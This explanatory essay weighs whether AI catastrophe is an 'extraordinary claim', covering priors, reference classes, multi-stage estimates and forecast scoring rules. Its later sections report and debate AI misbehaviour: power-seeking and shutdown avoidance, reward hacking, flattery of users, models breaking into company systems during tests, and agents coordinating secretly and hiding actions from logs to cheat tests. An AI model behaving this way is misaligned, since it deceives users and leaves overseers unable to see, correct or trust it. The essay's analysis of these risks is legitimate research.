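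Before December 1942, nobody had produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The claim that a pile of uranium and graphite under a Chicago sports stadium would do so was unfamiliar, and its consequences would be enormous, but the people who built the pile did not think it improbable. Physicists had a theory that allowed it, and Enrico Fermi's team had measured how neutrons multiplied in smaller piles. A passer-by who knew none of this could reasonably have thought the experiment very unlikely to work.

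### Deming's stricter definition

Deming would restrict the word "extraordinary" much further. Following Hume, he calls a claim extraordinary only if a massive body of evidence supports its exact opposite. Extraordinary evidence is then a very large number of observations. If people have seen a piece of lead fall a million times, he writes, it takes a million and one observations of lead floating in the air to establish that it can. By this definition, the claim that a machine could fly was never extraordinary, because the stones that people had seen fall had no wings or engines.

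He worries that people use the maxim to protect orthodox opinion. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cooling. They cited glass spherules, iridium and traces of wildfire in sediments of that age. Two critics called this an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence. Geologists still dispute whether the impact happened, but calling the claim extraordinary doesn't establish how likely those traces would be without an impact.

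Deming is right that novelty alone doesn't make a claim extraordinary. A book chapter with the same title as his article, *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, also calls it irrational to demand extraordinary evidence for claims that are merely amazing or bizarre. But it accepts the demand for any claim known to be highly improbable, such as the neighbour's jackpot, even without a mass of exactly opposite observations.

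The number of observations is also a poor measure of evidence. Someone who has seen 10,000 white swans needs to see only one black swan, at close range and in good light, to believe that black swans exist, because such a sighting would be very improbable if there were none.

Deming's demand for an exact match causes a further problem, because no two experiments are identical in every detail. He argues that if a successful experiment in cold fusion, the production of nuclear energy at around room temperature, differs in one detail from the earlier failures, those failures no longer count, which leaves one result in favour and none against. But somebody who drops a piece of lead in a new kitchen has also changed a detail, and she can still expect it to fall because a million earlier pieces did. People have to judge which differences matter, just as they do when choosing a reference class. Physicists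 also had indirect reasons to doubt cold fusion, since their theory predicted almost no fusion at such temperatures and they failed to find the radiation it should have produced.

### When the stakes are high

In 1939 Fermi thought there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would lead to a chain reaction. As the physicist Leo Szilard later told it, their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said about 10%. Rabi didn't dispute the number, but he objected to ignoring the risk, replying that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

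Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of collapsing this winter, a collapse would do $500 million of damage, and draining the reservoir would cost $2 million and remove the danger. The expected loss from doing nothing is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, so draining the reservoir is worthwhile, as it would be at any probability above 0.4% (2/500). If a collapse would do only $50 million of damage, its probability would still be 1%, but the threshold would rise to 4%, so draining the reservoir would not be worthwhile.

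Weak evidence can justify acting on a risk even when it is far too weak to justify believing that the disaster will happen. Suppose a dam has a 0.1% chance of collapsing, and an inspector then finds a crack that is five times as likely to appear in a dam that will collapse as in one that won't. The chance of collapse rises to about 0.5%. The owner should now drain the reservoir, even though the dam will probably hold.

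The threshold for evidence can also rise when a mistake would do more harm. Laplace noted that people demand much stronger proof before an execution than before a few months in prison, although the question of guilt is the same. Pigliucci and Boudry connect the burden of proof with Bayesian decision theory, which combines probabilities with the consequences of being wrong. This also helps explain why Shiffrin and his colleagues disagree about whether journals should publish unlikely results. Shiffrin would publish them readily but wait for strong evidence before accepting them, because he thinks most false leads do little harm. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers fears that false claims are almost impossible to dislodge once they are in print. The two could agree exactly on the chance that bees do arithmetic and still disagree about publishing the paper.

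The opposite error is to treat high stakes as a reason for belief, which counts the damage twice, once in the probability and again in the loss. Suppose the owner of the dam puts the chance of a collapse at 30% because it would be so terrible, although his evidence supports 1%. He would then calculate an expected loss of $150 million and pay $100 million for a repair that is worth $5 million to him.

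Laplace discussed a more extreme version, based on an argument of Pascal's. Witnesses say that God has promised an infinity of happy lives to people who obey a certain rule, so obeying seems worthwhile however doubtful the witnesses are. Laplace answered that liars have a reason to promise as much as they can, so the size of the promise makes the testimony less credible. Similarly, someone who asks for money to prevent a disaster becomes less credible if he describes a larger one whenever his listener hesitates.

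The size of an event can still affect its probability indirectly. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, so a magnitude 9 earthquake should have a much lower prior probability than a magnitude 6. This difference is based on the record of past earthquakes, so it would be equally justified if the larger earthquake were going to strike an empty desert, where it would do little damage.

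## Whether AI catastrophe is an extraordinary claim

A sceptic who applies the maxim to AI is making this argument:

1. A claim with a low prior probability needs strong evidence.
2. The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe has a low prior.
3. The evidence for it is not strong.
4. So it deserves a low probability.

Bayes' rule supports the first premise, and the conclusion follows if the other two are also true. Sceptics and their critics therefore argue mostly about the prior probability of an AI catastrophe and the strength of the evidence for it.

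They also need to say what they mean by "low", because the sceptical argument is consistent with a probability of 3% or 0.03%. A 3% chance is higher than the superforecasters gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and might justify a large public effort, while 0.03% would justify much less.

The argument also applies to someone who gives catastrophe only a 5% chance. If the prior is tiny, getting even to 5% takes strong evidence.

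### Thorstad's case for a low prior

In *Epistemics*, a series of blog posts, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) lists the belief that humanity faces a very high existential risk among claims that most observers find extraordinary. He writes that it isn't enough to show that such claims are physically possible or that a few considerations favour them. But his two worked examples are an economist's openness to UFO sightings and Yudkowsky's criticism of the Bank of Japan. These may show that some people in this debate have believed things on weak evidence, but they don't establish a prior probability for AI catastrophe. Thorstad's claim about most observers is also doubtful, since the median American in Rethink Priorities' poll gave extinction by AI a 15% chance. In any case, according to *Extraordinary claims*, an entry on the reasoning reference site Arbital, the number of people who believe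 a claim doesn't affect whether it is extraordinary.

Thorstad (2026) makes a more developed case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Many people who fear a loss of control rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad separates three claims within this idea. The first is that power would help most agents achieve their goals. The second is that most agents will therefore pursue power. The third, which the argument for catastrophe depends on, is that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

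He accepts that power is useful but thinks the other two claims are much harder to establish. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI would have to care so little about the consequences that it would accept the ruin of humanity.

Small faults in an AI's goals wouldn't be enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would fear it. Researchers have found larger faults. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand human instructions and morality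 far better.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in a simplified model, an agent with most possible sets of goals does best by keeping its options open, and therefore by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that counting possible goals doesn't show which goals training will produce. Similarly, a man who meets an old woman at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, but the fact that three of these four options are crimes doesn't make him likely to commit one.

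The same objection applies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that an AI could end up with any of a huge number of possible goals, nearly all of them incompatible with human survival. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, grants that this argument has some force but denies that it justifies their confidence.

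Thorstad gives good reasons to reject near-certainty, and his bank robbery example is a reason to lower the prior somewhat. He also argues that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking don't establish it, but that doesn't show that it is very improbable.

Thorstad also asks for more than a catastrophe requires. His version of the claim concerns "a wide range" of intelligent agents, while Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a single power-hungry AI might be enough even if the vast majority were well behaved. The few people who have tried to conquer the world have killed tens of millions. Thorstad could answer that the well-behaved AIs would help to stop the rogue one.

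The argument also does not cover people who use AI to kill. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that many people mistakenly dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. In his view, the underlying problem is that such systems would give people great power and make dangerous technologies easier to create. A lay person who finds a rogue superintelligence absurd has judged only one way AI could cause a catastrophe.

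### Does a "nontrivial" chance need an argument?

Some of Thorstad's opponents reply that the probability doesn't have to be high, because even a 1% chance matters enormously if the future of humanity is at stake. Thorstad answers that calling a probability "nontrivial" adds no support for it. Anyone can invent a dreadful future, such as everybody being tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and claim that it deserves 1%. At most 100 mutually exclusive futures can have a 1% chance each, and people can invent far more than 100, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. He concludes that strong claims about the future start with a trivial probability, and that anyone who wants to assign a higher one must argue for it.

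The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people he criticizes, says this misreads him. He used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works. A theory that is probably false can still affect what we should do. He also objects that people disagree about which claims are implausible, so neither side can treat its own prior as the default and put the whole burden of proof on the other.

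Both are partly right. High stakes are not evidence that the probability is as high as 1%. But Thorstad's counting argument works best against detailed stories. He applies it to a theory in which existential risk is high now, soon falls by four or five orders of magnitude and then stays low for perhaps a million years. The claim that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is much less specific. It allows for many causes and implies nothing about the next million years, so the probability has to be divided among far fewer alternatives.

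### The claim that the danger is ordinary

The maxim has a corollary that it is unreasonable to demand extraordinary evidence for an ordinary claim, which Arbital's *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* credits to the writer Gwern Branwen. Some people who argue that AI is a serious risk think sceptics do this. Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts from the idea that creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves is "playing with fire". On this view, people should expect danger by default.

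*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a LessWrong post by blake8086 (2023), argues that AI's danger is an ordinary claim and its safety an extreme one. The argument has five steps: AI keeps getting better; greater intelligence always helps; nobody knows how to align AI with human values; resources are finite, so AI will compete with us for them; and once an AI is more intelligent than we are, we can't stop it.

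The claim about progress looks stronger now than in 2023, because AI has improved a great deal since then. But continued improvement doesn't guarantee that AI will surpass people at everything that matters for taking power.

Intelligence usually helps, but it isn't always decisive. A brilliant prisoner may stay in his cell because the guards have the keys. An AI connected to power grids, banks and laboratories would be in a better position, so this step in the argument depends on what access people give it.

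A commenter on the post challenged the claim about alignment, arguing that a product has to do roughly what its users want, so any AI that companies can sell is already aligned well enough for its present abilities. The usual answer is that alignment good enough for a chatbot may be disastrous in a superintelligence. The commenter replied that this assumes a sudden leap in capability, whereas developers might improve alignment and capability together.

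Groups can compete for resources without eliminating each other. Countries, for example, compete for oil and still trade. Whether an AI would leave people enough to live on depends on its goals and on how much it could gain by taking everything. We can't infer either from the fact that resources are finite.

The claim that people can't stop a more intelligent AI is the least certain. Even if they can't stop a system that already has power, they might notice the danger and act before it gains power.

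If a sympathetic reader gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is about 33%. That is a frightening chance of catastrophe, but not the near-certainty one would expect from five "axioms". If she gives each step 50%, the chance falls to 3%. Another commenter observed that everyone thinks their own conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so feeling that way can't make a claim ordinary.

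These objections are weaker against the simpler argument that building AI is like playing with fire. It is reasonable to be wary of building something more capable than ourselves. But most fires don't burn the house down, and we can't use the comparison to determine whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 50%.

### Rival reference classes

To put a number on the prior, people look for similar past cases, and their choice largely settles the result:

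| Reference class | What happened | Main weakness as a guide to AI |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | None has killed a tenth of humanity within five years | Very few could act without a person directing them |
| Predicted apocalypses | None has ended humanity | Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction |
| Species | Most that ever lived are extinct, typically after a million years or more | Most died out from slow natural causes |
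| Less capable groups facing more capable ones | Many lost their land, their independence or most of their people | Both sides were human, and disease often did much of the killing |

Even a single row can give very different answers. If a mammal species typically lasts a million years, its chance of extinction in a given century is about 0.01%. But most kinds of large mammal in North America, including mammoths, died out around the end of the last ice age, after humans had arrived, though a changing climate may have contributed. Which of these examples people think of will depend on whether they are already sceptical or worried.

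Suppose a sceptic counts 1,000 important technologies, none of which caused a catastrophe. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%. A worried person counts 20 encounters between unequal groups and finds that ten were catastrophic for the weaker side, which suggests 50%. The counts are invented, but they show how much two careful people's starting estimates can differ. Their odds differ by a factor of about 1,000, so the sceptic needs evidence about 1,000 times as strong to reach the same conclusion.

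Someone who is unsure which class AI belongs to can average the priors for each class, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to fit. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will behave like past technologies and a 10% chance that it will behave like a more capable rival, her prior is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. If she lowers the chance of a rival to 1%, her prior is about 0.6%. In both cases most of the risk comes from the possibility that AI will behave like a rival, even though she thinks this is less likely. Thorstad could fairly ask what justifies the 10%, and she would have to answer with facts about AI, such as how independently it acts and whether it pursues goals of its own.

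*Red teaming existential risk from AI* takes a more extreme position, arguing that any estimate of the threat from technology should start at zero because the base rate of human extinction is zero. This can't work as a literal prior, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A person who started there couldn't change her mind even while the catastrophe was happening.

Experts also argue from competing reference classes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, said that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled in the long run, compared permanent safety to complex software that must never have a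 bug. The two men agree about what AI can do now and that extinction is unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Koçak and colleagues found this pattern across the debate on existential risk, where speakers differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

### Counting steps and counting routes

Another way to estimate the risk is to break it into parts. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog did this when he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Harms sets out his five stages in a reply. Each probability below assumes that everything above it has happened:

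| What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to prevent catastrophic misalignment | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods fail too | 30% |
| Nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog calls himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, and still considers 2.6% an insane risk to run.

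People can estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the stages that lead to it. Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the "multiple stage fallacy". People list many stages, hesitate to give any of them a very high probability and end up with a tiny product. They also forget to revise the probability of each later stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, or overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome.

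If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so better methods are also more likely to fail. Suppose this raises their chance of failure from 30% to 60%, and the chance that nobody stops the AI from 40% to 60%. The product then triples to 7.8%. Bentham's Bulldog says he already took the earlier failures into account. If so, and if every stage is necessary, multiplying his estimates is correct.

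Bentham's Bulldog divided the catastrophe into stages. Harms shows that the same trick can produce a high estimate of the risk when it is applied to survival. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it every year. Someone who feels that 99% is a modest estimate of the chance of surviving each year will conclude that humanity has a 63% chance of dying out within 100 years, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

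Counting more routes to disaster also raises the estimate. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of disaster at 2.6% from misaligned AI and 8% from people misusing AI. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.974 × 0.92, or 89.6%, so the chance of at least one is 10.4%. A pessimist might add five more routes at 2% each, such as a gradual loss of human influence or a danger nobody has thought of. If all seven are independent, the chance of at least one rises to 19%.

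A long list of routes to catastrophe can mislead as badly as a long list of stages. A person may give each route a 2% chance because anything lower feels overconfident, even though each route is a chain of events that may be far less likely. The routes may also share a requirement. If all five extra routes need the same unlikely breakthrough, they will tend to happen together or not at all, and the total chance of catastrophe will be lower than if they were independent.

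Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who puts the risk of doom at around 10%, suspects that an AI catastrophe depends more on several conditions all being met than on any one of several routes being enough. He notes that estimates like Carlsmith's come out low when they break the risk into stages. The method may be biased, or disaster may really require several things to go wrong, and he thinks people should give some weight to both explanations. He treats a great AI catastrophe and any extinction that follows as separate steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that extinction should be analysed separately from accidents and the collapse of civilisation.

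The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers several safety techniques, any one of which would be enough to prevent catastrophe. If there are ten, each with a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But if the same kind of deception defeats them all, the chance may be close to 10%. So optimists who list many safeguards and pessimists who list many routes to catastrophe both have to show that the items on their lists aren't correlated.

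### Can the evidence support a number?

Even people who accept a moderate prior may doubt that the evidence adds much. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that none of the three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic works for AI.

Car insurers estimate risk from past cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past case is similar enough to extinction by AI for forecasters to do the same. They accept that choosing a reference class always involves some judgement, but think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

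She can also calculate a probability from a theory. Sherlock Holmes put his chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he knew the man was searching a fixed set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Scientists can make similar calculations for asteroids, but no comparable theory predicts how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". After months of discussion in the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or higher, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the same kind of speculation that ordinary people engage in. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes existential risk seriously, also says there is no standard method for calculating it.

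They suspect that the numbers are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Sempere describes a related problem with the arguments. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case for danger, while people who think the idea is nonsense usually move on, so nobody puts the same effort into the case against. A newcomer will therefore find the case for danger more polished, whether or not it is true. This is a reason to be less swayed when an argument seems unanswerable, though it's unclear how much less.

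A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). He argued that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers, and that words such as "negligible" only make those forecasts harder to check. Other dangers also lack a clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance, and they raised it to 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that numbers can be useful for unusual events, but those forecasters had a date within months, a visible military build-up and earlier invasions to learn from, and people estimating the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 have no equivalent.

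In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that would help even if the danger is negligible, and the reader suggested that policies should also work if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't support the sceptic's conclusion that the probability is low, either, because if past cases and theory can't justify an estimate of 10%, they can't justify one of 0.01%. A person who accepts their argument about method should call the risk unknown, within a wide range, and distrust precise estimates. She still has to act as if some probabilities were more reasonable than others, because leaving AI unrestricted is also a decision.

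### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

Since the earlier arguments appeared, people have been able to observe how AI systems behave. Bentham's Bulldog wrote that existing models are nice and friendly. Harms disagreed, citing xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began flattering users after it was trained on human approval. Bentham's Bulldog then conceded that "unable to act independently" described earlier models better than "nice" did. Disclosures in the summer of 2026 revealed that models had entered real companies' systems during tests. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately. They set up an illicit message board to coordinate and found ways to keep their actions out of OpenAI's logs so that they could cheat on their tests.

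The value of this evidence depends on how much more probable such behaviour would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. It would be unsurprising before a catastrophe, but it also fits a future in which developers find these faults in weak systems and gradually fix them. Suppose somebody thinks such behaviour had a 90% chance of appearing by now if AI will cause a catastrophe and a 60% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 2% estimate to 3%. If they thought the behaviour much less likely in a safe future, say 9%, the ratio would be 10 and their estimate should rise from 2% to 17%.

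A ratio near the lower of these seems easier to defend, because none of the incidents tested whether an AI could defeat humanity or would want to. In Bentham's Bulldog's chain, they bear most directly on an earlier stage, whether ordinary training prevents serious misalignment. If they raised his estimate of the chance that it fails from 30% to 60% and changed nothing else, his total would double to 5.2%.

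Some AI incidents are stronger evidence of catastrophic risk than others. Flattery shows that training on approval can teach a system to please people instead of helping them. Evading logs is more worrying because several safety plans depend on people being able to see what an AI does, but a system might also evade logs because it learned to pass tests by any means, without having any wider goal. A break-in is also weaker evidence if the model mistook its target for part of an exercise.

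Good behaviour should also lower an estimate of the risk. With the figures above, a record without misbehaviour has a 10% chance if catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if not, so it should lower a 2% estimate to about 0.5%. Harms says he wouldn't believe current models were aligned even if everything seemed fine, because human values are complex and fragile. He can consistently remain unconvinced after seeing good behaviour, but he would have to lower his estimate at least slightly if misbehaviour would have raised it.

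Thorstad's evidence from language models has the opposite weakness. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the old fear that a machine would take instructions literally because it didn't understand them, but only weak evidence against the possibility of a machine that understands human morality and doesn't care about it, since such a machine would give the same answer. Thorstad notes that a system intent on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce its plans.

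### Whether safety carries the same burden

To say that AI will certainly be safe is to give catastrophe a probability of zero, which no finite amount of evidence can justify. Few informed sceptics go that far. LeCun calls the dangers overstated and manageable, and Thorstad says that those who warn of them haven't established them.

Saying the risk is extremely small is also a strong claim. Someone who moves from 1% to one in 100,000 needs evidence that is about 1,000 times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't. A few years of chatbots behaving politely can't provide evidence that strong. Moving from 1% to 99% takes evidence that is about 9,800 times as likely if AI is unsafe as if it is safe. Harms, who is very pessimistic, thinks a newcomer who became as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading their book would be making a mistake.

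Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, because they think governments shouldn't limit freedom based on contested guesses. This principle is about who has to justify a policy, and doesn't affect how likely a catastrophe is. Most countries follow a different principle for new drugs, and require a company to show that a drug is reasonably safe before selling it, even when nobody has strong evidence that it is dangerous. Two people could agree on a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe and still disagree about whether developers should have to show that their systems are safe or regulators should have to justify restricting them.

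## Calibration, and why rare events are hard to score

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% may wonder whether to trust her estimates. One test is calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, at every level of probability. But this test requires many forecasts, and a calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily a useful one.

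### Calibrated, informative or lucky

Suppose a commuter's train is late on 30 of 200 mornings. If she forecasts a 15% chance of a delay every morning, she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to catch an earlier train. Her neighbour says 60% on the ten snowy mornings, when the train is late six times, and 13% on the other 190, when it is late 24 times. He is calibrated too, but he also gives higher probabilities, on average, to the mornings when the train is late. Statisticians call this ability discrimination.

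A forecaster can also be good at ranking events by likelihood and still be badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after their checks, its average stated chance was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. It solved three of the eight problems it had given a probability in the eighties, and two of the 42 in the fifties. A mathematician could use the model's probabilities to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict how many it would solve.

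Lay people may also be more reliable at ranking extinction risks than at estimating their probabilities, since changing the format of the XPT's survey altered their probabilities far more than their ranking of AI against other dangers. But nobody can check that ranking against actual outcomes.

A forecaster who only ever says 1% or 99% sounds more confident than one who says 40% or 60%. She is also more useful if both are calibrated, but her confidence is not evidence that she is calibrated. One striking success is not evidence either, since an analyst who correctly predicted a crash may have predicted one every year. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes around 100 separate questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from someone who made a few lucky guesses.

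Even a long forecasting record can mislead people who check it too early. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes a simulation of 100,000 events in which the forecaster knew the exact probabilities. Her forecasts still looked too low until the last deadline had passed. A question resolves as soon as its event happens, but stays open until the deadline if the event never happens, so the early results contain too many yeses. Anyone who grades forecasts about AI "by 2030" in 2026 has the same problem.

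### Two ways to keep score

A scoring rule grades calibration and discrimination together. These are the two most common:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Logarithmic score = ln(the probability given to what happened)

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. The worst possible Brier score is 1, though some writers double the score, making the worst 2. Logarithmic scores become more negative as forecasts get worse. A forecaster's result is her average score over many questions.

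The commuter who always says 15% has a Brier score of 0.128, and her neighbour who watches the weather has 0.117. ChatGPT scored 0.351 on its geometry problems, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. A constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.093 but been useless for choosing between problems.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. If the true chance of an event is q, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to:

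q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't control the first term, which comes from luck. The second is the penalty for her error, and it is zero only when p equals q.

Some plausible scoring rules lack this property. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, examined a system in which earthquake forecasters in effect bet against one another. With three or more competitors, a forecaster who leaned away from the others' average could expect to beat one who stated the true probability. If most forecasts were too high, for example, a forecaster could gain an advantage by going too low.

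A good score may also reflect easy questions. Someone who correctly gives 1% to a long list of rare events can expect a Brier score of 0.0099, while someone who correctly gives 50% to coin tosses gets 0.25. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows how forecasters can exploit this. A forecaster whose average is 0.16 can improve it by skipping every question with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the exact chance. An excellent average on unlikely disasters therefore means little until we compare it with other people's scores on the same questions.

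### Three hundred rare events

Suppose one forecaster gives each event of some kind a 1% chance of happening, and another gives it 0.1%. To find out who is right, a researcher picks 300 independent events of that kind and waits to see whether any happen. The chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰ if the first forecaster is right and 0.999³⁰⁰ if the second is.

| Events that happen | Chance if the truth is 1% | Chance if the truth is 0.1% | Likelihood ratio |
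|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 74% | 15 in favour of 0.1% |
| One | 15% | 22% | 1.5 in favour of 0.1% |
| Two | 22% | 3.3% | 6.7 in favour of 1% |
| Three or more | 58% | 0.4% | about 160 in favour of 1% |

Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance of happening, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none happens, the result favours the lower forecast, but not decisively. An onlooker who had thought the 1% forecaster ten times as likely to be right would end up only 60% confident in the other. If one happened, she would learn almost nothing about which forecaster was right. Several would have to happen to come close to settling the question, and if the events are disasters, nobody wants that. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% equally well would take about 3,000 events.

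Serafini and colleagues give a larger example, with 10,000 squares on a map. One forecast gives each square a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gives a third of that. If two to twelve squares have earthquakes, the comparison is undecided, even though the forecasts imply averages of ten and about three such squares. Earthquake scientists can wait for more earthquakes, but we have only one civilisation to observe, and the dangers it faces are neither independent nor alike.

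The disagreement also has little effect on the Brier score. If the true probability of a disaster is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to the expected score. A forecast of 49.1% for a fair coin adds the same amount, even though that error would hardly matter to anyone and the first understates the risk of a disaster tenfold.

Under the logarithmic rule, the expected cost of an error is:

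q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The logarithmic rule's penalty is 0.0141 for the error on the rare event and 0.00016 for the error on the coin, so the first is about 87 times as large. The logarithmic rule depends on the ratio between the probabilities, while the Brier rule depends on the difference between them.

The two rules differ most for a forecast of zero. Serafini and colleagues give an example in which the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, comparable to one estimate for a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. On average, someone who calls the earthquake impossible gets a better Brier score than someone who says 0.3%. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of zero scores minus infinity if the earthquake happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that no later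 success can make up for that score, and they recommend the logarithmic rule for tournaments about threats to humanity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also favor it for very small probabilities or for rare events with grave consequences. *The problem with the Brier score* advises against using the Brier score to compare forecasts at all.

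The drawback is that one surprise can decide a whole contest. If one of the 300 events happens, the 0.1% forecaster loses 2.3 points more than his rival, and he needs about 254 questions on which nothing happens to make up the difference. A better scoring rule also can't make up for missing data. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the sum of a forecaster's logarithmic scores measures the probability he gave to the whole set of outcomes. If none of the 300 events happens, the two totals differ by 2.7, the logarithm of the same ratio of 15.

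### From the middle of the scale to the end

People tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, as they did with deaths from botulism, underestimate that of very likely ones, and avoid answers close to 0 or 100%, according to research reviewed in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022). One reason is that people who feel they lack information move their estimates towards 50%. Another is that when the true probability is near zero, there is little room to guess too low.

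Analysts can correct for this by raising a forecaster's odds to some power, which they choose using forecasts whose outcomes they know. A power of 2 turns the 15% that the median American gave for extinction by AI into 3%, because odds of 15 to 85 become 225 to 7,225. A power of one half turns the 15% into 30%. In a large geopolitical tournament, the best power was usually above 1 but sometimes below it. We have no outcomes for extinction from which to choose the power, so we can't use this method to decide whether to lower or raise the 15%.

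Readers distort small probabilities as well. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, which holds that people treat very low probabilities as higher than they are. The paper proposes adjusting the published number so that readers perceive the right one. That might help people who read a forecast, but people who learn about a risk from experience often neglect it, as the button-pressing students did.

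A good record in the middle of the probability scale does not show how well someone judges very unlikely events. Two forecasters could give identical, well-calibrated answers to 1,000 questions, all between 5% and 95%, yet treat less likely events differently. One might say 1% out of habit, while the other tries to work out whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 100,000. The tasks also differ, because a forecaster can often improve a 40% estimate by following the news, but choosing between 0.1% and 0.001% for a disaster requires some understanding of how it would come about.

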